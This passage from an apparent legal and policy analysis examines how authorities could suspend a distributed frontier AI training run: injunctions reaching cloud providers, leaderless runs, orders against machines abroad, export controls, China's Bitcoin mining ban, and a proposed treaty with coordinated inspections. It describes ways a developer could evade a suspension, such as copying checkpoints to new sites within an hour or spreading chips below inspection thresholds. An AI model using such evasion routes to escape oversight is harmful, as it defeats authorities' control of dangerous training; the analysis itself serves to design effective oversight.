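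- **B receives a copy on day 41 and leaves the machines on.** B now knows that the developer is breaking a court order with B's equipment. Whether that makes B an active participant is open to argument.
- **C hears nothing.** The injunction does not bind C, which can keep its machines running without being in contempt of court.
- **D receives a copy abroad.** It has notice, but whether a US court can enforce the order there depends on its power over a foreign company.
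- **E, a fifth company, knows of the order and accepts the work on day 60.** This is the clearest case, because E begins to help only after learning that the help is unlawful.

Two earlier cases about internet companies support different answers for B. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an injunction against people who had posted defamatory statements about them. A federal appeals court held that the website carrying the posts did not have to remove them, since doing nothing was not active help. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal trial court in New York found that Cloudflare could not keep serving a music site whose operators were under an injunction. Cloudflare's services were automatic and the operators could have used another provider, but Cloudflare knew about the injunction and was still helping people reach the site.

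B is more like Cloudflare than like the website. It supplies electricity, cooling, network connections and repairs every day, and without them the training would stop. But the 2015 decision came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. An authority that wanted certainty would make B and C parties to the case, though it would need a legal claim against each. A statute that explicitly required providers to stop when they received notice would be quicker.

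### A developer who refuses

If the developer refuses to comply, a court can impose daily fines and jail the officers responsible. Employees with notice of an injunction also have a personal duty to obey it. Engineers who can end the training jobs would have to choose whether to obey their employer or the court, and one willing engineer with the right access might be able to stop every site.

If nobody inside the company cooperates, the authority needs the providers' help. Stopping A, B and C would remove 90 percent of the computing power in the example. In this situation, a developer that rents its machines is easier to stop than one that owns them. A company that trains only in its own data centers has no independent provider that can cut it off, so officers might have to enter the buildings.

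Timing matters more when the developer refuses to comply. The training software would detect within about a minute that A's machines were gone, and copying a checkpoint to another company could take less than an hour. If the authority cut off A in the morning and notified B in the afternoon, the developer could have moved the checkpoint before B had read the order.

Providers might also hesitate to carry out an order. A provider that cuts off a large customer by mistake could be sued for breach of contract, while one that waits for legal advice faces little penalty until a court holds it in contempt. A law could reverse these incentives by protecting providers that act on an order in good faith and fining those that delay.

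### A run with nobody in charge

Most open runs so far have had an identifiable developer, such as Covenant AI or Prime Intellect. Under the FRONTIER Act's definitions, a company that starts such a run could be a frontier developer even if it owned none of the machines, but only if the run is above 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 0.5% of that.

A larger run could have no company behind it, with its software, data and payments all on a peer-to-peer network. An informal group can still be a defendant in some circumstances. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a US financial regulator sued a group whose members governed a trading system by voting with tokens. The court let the regulator serve the group through a chat box and an online forum. Nobody appeared in its defense, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $640,000 and shut down its website.

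That approach gives the authority a name to put on the order and a place to post it. People who saw the posted order and kept contributing machines might then be members of the group or active participants in its breach. But the authority would still have to find those who ignored the order, one at a time.

A court can do little under Rule 65(d) without a defendant, because an order reaches other participants only if they are acting with someone it already binds. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alemite v. Staff* (1930) that a court cannot "enjoin the world at large". A legislature can write rules for everyone, so stopping a run with nobody in charge probably requires a law or regulation that forbids supplying machines to it. The authority would then have to publicize the ban where participants look for instructions, and act against companies that provide the run's storage or network connections.

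The FRONTIER Act has a related gap, because an order can cover every later version of a suspended model but bind only the developer and people connected with it. If somebody leaked the day-40 checkpoint and strangers continued training it, the order would cover the model but might not bind the strangers. Kryś and colleagues note that the later stages of training, which build new abilities on an existing model, are especially well suited to decentralized networks, so the strangers could find an unfinished model useful.

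### What the order would have to say

In the four-provider example, an effective order on day 40 would need at least these terms:

1. **The run.** The order names the developer and gives the run's internal name, start date and cloud accounts. It also covers any weights calculated from the current ones. A digital fingerprint of the checkpoint would not be enough by itself, because it changes after a single training step.
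2. **The places.** The order covers training at every site, whoever owns the machines, including sites that the developer adds later.
3. **The coordinating services.** The developer and the host must stop the program that merges the sites' work, along with any backup. The developer must also end the job at each site, because some learners continue without a syncer.
4. **Transfer and resumption.** Nobody may send the weights or checkpoints to a new site or resume the run from them. The developer keeps one secure copy so that it can resume if the order ends.
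5. **Notice.** The authority delivers the order to the developer, all four providers and the host of the syncer within the same hour, each with instructions for its own part.
6. **Reports.** Within a day, the developer lists under oath every site, provider and copy of the checkpoint. The providers confirm when the job ended and report any new request for machines from the developer.
7. **The end.** The order gives an expiry date and the conditions for lifting it earlier.

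The FRONTIER Act requires the first and last of these in some form, and a timeline for compliance. It also covers resumption from the suspended weights. The Secretary could add the other terms as restrictions, but the July text does not require them.

A ban on resuming from the checkpoint still lets the developer start over with new weights. If the developer did this on day 40 with its full computing power, the new run would end on day 140, only 40 days after the first was due to end. To prevent this, the order would also have to forbid substantially similar runs and define "similar," perhaps by the amount of computation and the model's intended abilities.

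The list of sites may be the most valuable item in the developer's report because it completes the authority's list of providers. A false answer under oath is a crime that prosecutors can prove later. Government evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE draft proposes, could check the list against internal records.

### The risk of overbreadth

Critics could fairly object that an order this wide would harm people who have done nothing wrong. A provider that switched off a whole building would cut off hospitals, banks and researchers who rent other machines there. An order to a storage company could block access to files that have nothing to do with AI. A ban on similar runs might stop ordinary research, and the FRONTIER Act's rule on derived models could cover harmless small models that learned from a suspended one.

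Binding a provider as a knowing helper also raises a problem of fairness. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and the right to apply to have it lifted. The provider might lose a large contract without a chance to object.

Tying the order to the run can fix much of this. Each provider would stop one customer's job and leave its other customers alone. The order could also let a provider ask the court or agency for a correction within a day or two, while the job stays suspended. The FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days serve a similar purpose, as does its requirement to lift any part of an order that the danger no longer justifies.

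But a narrow order is harder to check. If the developer may still use A's 40,000 chips for other work, A will see that the chips are busy but may not be able to tell whether they are continuing the suspended run under another name. If the order bars the developer from using those chips at all, A only has to confirm that the developer's account is idle, but the developer can't use them for lawful work either.

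A reasonable compromise would be to bar the developer from large training jobs on any provider's machines for the first few weeks, while allowing small experiments and service to existing customers. The authority could narrow the order to the suspended run once inspectors had examined the developer's list of sites and its remaining jobs. The broader ban would harm the developer, which is a good reason to require strong evidence of danger before issuing the order.

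## Can an order stop machines in other countries?

An order can often stop machines abroad, but only by acting on someone within the issuing state's reach. A state may regulate some conduct outside its borders, but it may not send officers to enforce those rules on another state's territory without permission, a limit that the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case in 1927. If the developer in the four-provider example is American, US marshals still cannot enter provider D's building and switch off the machines. The US government must act through a company or person with something to lose in the United States, such as property, staff, customers or a supply of chips.

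### A domestic developer using machines abroad

The example as it stands is the easiest case. A court with power over a person can order that person to stop doing something in another country. In *Steele v. Bulova* (1952), a Texas resident was stamping the name "Bulova" on watches in Mexico City, and the US Supreme Court held that a federal court could order him to stop. A developer could comply without travelling, because its engineers can end the job at D from the United States.

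The order needs a statute that covers foreign sites. US courts presume that a law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court explained in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Court applied this presumption to the trademark law behind *Steele* and limited the law to uses of a trademark in US commerce. If a suspension statute did not mention sites abroad, a developer could argue that it does not apply to them. The government could answer that the developer controls the run from the United States, but it would be safer for the statute to cover foreign sites explicitly.

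Conflicts with local law should be rare here. Mexico had already canceled Steele's registration of the name, so the American order did not contradict Mexican law. In *Vanity Fair Mills v. T. Eaton* (1956), by contrast, a federal appeals court declined to stop a Canadian company from using a trademark it had registered in Canada. Few countries would require a foreign customer to keep using rented computers. D's contract may oblige the developer to pay for them, but it can do so while they sit idle.

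The government does not need the other state's help if the developer obeys. If the developer refuses, penalties at home will not by themselves stop D's machines, which keep running until someone with access to them ends the job.

### A domestic provider with a data center abroad

Suppose instead that D is the foreign data center of an American cloud company. The closest dispute concerned a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US investigators obtained a warrant for them in 2013. Microsoft could have retrieved the emails from the United States but refused, arguing that the law behind the warrant did not apply to data held abroad. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016.

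Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, while the case was before the Supreme Court. Providers under US jurisdiction must now preserve and hand over data in their control, inside or outside the country. The act could help investigators get records of a training run in Dublin, but it gives them no power to stop the run. A suspension statute could similarly cover machines in a provider's control, inside or outside the country.

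The CLOUD Act also lets a provider ask the court to drop a demand that would make it break the law of a country with a data-sharing agreement with the United States, but only if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States. The same exception in a suspension statute would not protect the run in the example, because the developer is American.

The host state may be able to block the order if the provider works through a local subsidiary. In the 1960s the US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, to stop its French subsidiary from delivering trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors asked a court to put a temporary administrator in charge so that the subsidiary could fulfill the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in 1965.

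An administrator could keep a data center running in the same way. But making trailers requires only a factory and a buyer, while a training run also requires a developer that keeps sending work. Seizing the data center would help a developer that wanted to defy the order, but would achieve little if the developer had already stopped sending work.

### A foreign developer on foreign machines

When both the developer and the provider are foreign, a US court may have nobody it can order to stop. Under *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), an American court can hear claims against a company over conduct anywhere in the world only if the company is essentially at home in the court's state, which usually means it is headquartered or incorporated there. A subsidiary's large sales in California did not let Argentine plaintiffs sue Daimler there over events in Argentina.

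The government can still freeze the developer's US property, bar Americans from dealing with it, and restrict its supply of chips. These measures make a training run more expensive but do not shut it down.

The remaining option is to ask the other state to act. Treaties on legal assistance mostly concern evidence in criminal cases, and the process is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about 10 months on average to answer foreign requests, while the run in the example has only 60 days left when the order arrives. Even a fast process would not help if the other government supports the developer or is the developer.

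### Provider D

D may be a foreign company that also does business in the United States, which would give an American court some power over it. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a Canadian firm had won orders against a former distributor, which then left the country and kept selling online. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. Google was not a party to the dispute and had its headquarters in California, but it did business in British Columbia and its search results helped the distributor break the earlier orders.

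The Canadian judges said Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it meant breaking another country's law. Google then persuaded a US court to block enforcement of the order in the United States. In 2018 a judge in British Columbia still refused to change the order, because the US court had not found that removing the websites from its search results would violate US law. D might therefore not be excused from an order just because its own government disapproved. It would need a local law that required it to keep serving the developer.

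Some countries have laws against obeying foreign orders. An EU regulation from 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions. In November 2018, days after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, the phone and internet company Telekom Deutschland cut off service to the German branch of the Iranian bank Melli. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the ban applied even though no US authority had contacted Telekom. It said a German court could cancel the cutoff unless that would impose disproportionate costs on the company, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

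The EU's list covers US laws on Iran and Cuba, not AI, so a European D could obey a suspension order unless the EU added the law behind it. China's Ministry of Commerce adopted broader rules in January 2021 that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws whose reach it considers unjustified. The rules also let Chinese companies sue those that comply anyway.

If D has no business in the United States and the developer refuses to stop, the government may have to leave D's machines running. The immediate harm would be small, because D alone would not finish until day 640.

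D's complete copy of the weights is the greater problem, because the developer could add foreign machines one contract at a time, all starting from that copy. To finish by day 200, it would need 37.5 percent of the original computing power from day 40 onward, a little under four times D's share. If the whole run uses 100,000 chips, the developer would have to rent 27,500 beyond those D provides. Whoever issues an order to the domestic providers should therefore also try to find out who else near D could supply that many.

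### Chip supply as a lever

Export controls can affect companies that American courts cannot summon, because the United States controls the sale of many chips that other countries make with its technology. Kryś and colleagues expect the controls to stay relevant because splitting a training run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. They add that the very fast memory in the most advanced chips can make up nearly half their cost, which makes them too expensive for most buyers. They suggest that controls could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment that connects chips inside one machine. A developer who spreads a run over slow links still needs fast memory and this equipment at every site.

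*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, however, that sales controls provide no way to check what a buyer does with chips, detect resale through third countries, or stop a restricted company from renting the same computing power over the internet.

A new US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), addresses the rental gap. It took effect on November 19 and requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

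The limit is 12 million points on the US scale of chip performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,840, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. "Linked data centers", which share work and copy data as a unified whole, count together toward the limit. This should stop one company from avoiding the limit by splitting a customer's chips among its own buildings. It is unclear whether this would also cover a DiLoCo run at four unrelated companies. A license is also required if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips.

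The rule would not apply to the American developer in the example. If the developer were Chinese, D's 10,000 chips would exceed the limit 13 times over. But a data center that already served such a customer when the rule appeared must get a license within 90 days or face "future export restrictions". Counted from day 40, that deadline would fall on day 130, a month after the run was due to end. The restrictions would apply only to new chips, so D could keep using the ones it has.

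Export controls can work quickly against a company that needs constant deliveries. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Less than four weeks later, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped for lack of parts.

A data center with its chips installed is much less exposed. Rahman cites Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model, which had one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, D's 10,000 chips would have about 290 failures in the last 60 days of the run. Even if each failure destroyed a chip and D could buy no replacements, it would lose less than 3 percent of its capacity.

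A proposed change to the chips themselves, called offline licensing, would make this lever much faster. A chip would work only while it held a valid license, which the authorities would renew periodically. They could stop a run abroad by refusing to renew it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design that puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each of which counts down an allowance of computation. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. No working prototype exists, and most chips now in use could not be retrofitted. Other countries might also hesitate to buy chips that the US government could turn off.

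### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China halted its share of the worldwide Bitcoin mining network without help from other governments. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that guess at a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it adds the next block of transactions and earns new coins. The hash rate, which is the number of guesses per second, measures the network's computing power.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 75 percent of the hash rate in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021. On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's central government announced a crackdown on mining, and provinces began closing sites. Sichuan gave electricity companies until June 20 to cut off 26 suspected mining projects. Between mid-May and early July, the worldwide hash rate fell by about half, so most Chinese machines must have stopped.

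The Bitcoin network kept running without them. Its software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks to aim for one block every ten minutes. Blocks had been taking almost 14 minutes, so on July 3 the difficulty fell by 28 percent, the largest drop up to then. Many miners shipped their machines abroad. By August the United States had about 35 percent of the hash rate and Kazakhstan 18 percent. The total hash rate returned to its May level in December, about five months after its low point, helped by both new and relocated machines.

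Mining also resumed inside China. The Cambridge estimates show no Chinese mining in July and August, then 22 percent of the world total in September. The researchers located miners by their internet addresses, which a miner can disguise by connecting through another country. China's reported hash rate rose far more in September than the worldwide total, so some of the machines had probably been running earlier under foreign addresses. The Cambridge team concluded that miners were using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. The industry data service Hashrate Index still estimated China's share at about 14 percent in October 2025.

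The ban shows that a determined government can close large sites within weeks, especially when it controls the electricity companies. It is weaker evidence of how a similar order would affect a training run.

Bitcoin miners share almost nothing because each guess is independent of the others. A mining machine that has been in a shipping container for three months can start again with the latest block. A training replica, by contrast, needs the current weights, its own share of the text, fast connections among its chips, and regular merges with the other replicas. Bitcoin could also reduce the work required for each block when machines left, but a developer that loses 46 percent of its machines on day 40 of a 100-day run still has the same training to do and finishes 51 days late.

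Nobody directs Bitcoin's miners, so China had no single company that it could order to stop them all. A training run usually has a developer that a government could order to stop. But a developer with machines abroad can also recover faster than the miners did, because it only has to send a checkpoint, which may take an hour, whereas most miners had to move their hardware.

### An agreement to halt training everywhere

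If machines in other countries can continue a suspended run, the obvious remedy is for those countries to issue the same order. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prevent AI that is much more capable than humans at every mental task until people know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

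A coalition led by the United States and China would set these limits:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The hypothetical run, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be 200 times the limit. Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³ FLOP), INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B would all have needed approval.

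The coalition would also register chips and keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s, so each participant's machines alone would have exceeded the limit.

Distance between machines would not exempt a training run from the treaty. MIRI quotes the treaty's definition of a cluster, which includes chips connected at more than 25 gigabits per second and any chips "networked to perform workloads together". Core Automation's link between sites 9,000 miles apart ran at exactly 25 gigabits per second, which is not above the threshold, but the sites would still have counted as a cluster because they worked together. The machines with consumer graphics cards that trained Pluralis-8B could also count as one cluster. It is harder to prove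 that small, scattered machines belong to the same run, which is why MIRI later added the limit on memory.

At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks are reliable enough, partly because an owner could refuse to install the necessary software. Intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers would help find undeclared sites. For countries that did not join, Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions first, then other ways of disrupting the work if those failed.

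They acknowledge that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI abilities and the US lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms would gradually weaken the limits on computation. Many governments would find a ban on research harder to accept than a limit on data centers.

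A country could also leave the agreement and use its registered chips to start a large run. Scher and colleagues keep existing chips in service so that people can continue using current AI, and they rely on other members to respond in time. Registration would still remove much of the current difficulty of enforcing a suspension order, because officials in D's country would already know where the machines were and have a duty to stop them.

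### Inspecting a network across borders

Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network, because a run that uses a method like Decoupled DiLoCo continues after losing a site. The operator of a single site could also deny that the site was part of a larger network.

Rahman's study estimates that about 100 sites, each just under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, could match the computation that went into GPT-4. If inspectors closed ten sites one by one, the run would lose only about a tenth of its speed, and the other sites would have time to move their chips or erase records. Inspectors could preserve the records and checkpoints by entering all the known sites in the same hour, before anyone gave a warning.

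Doing this across borders requires several governments to share a list of suspects in advance, and one leak could spoil the operation. Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China could each demand inspections at random or on suspicion. Without the treaty, inspectors need each host country's consent. Rahman also notes that one country's whistleblower program cannot easily reach people who work on another country's secret project.

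### Talks between the United States and China

In late 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments were talking about AI, but not about joint limits on training. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a September summit had produced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House did not make clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

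The dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met there on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

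None of these announced steps requires either country to stop a training run at the other's request. If provider D were in China, an American official could use the incident channel to describe the danger and ask for help, but Chinese officials could decline. The channel might still save days because officials would know whom to call.

Scher and colleagues expect any full agreement to begin with measures that build confidence and openness, and the dialogue could be one such measure. Export controls work against that confidence. The US rule on rented computing power took effect on the day the presidents met, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who count the new chip curbs among the threats to the détente. The United States may therefore have to choose between restricting China's access to chips and gaining its help with machines that an American order cannot reach.
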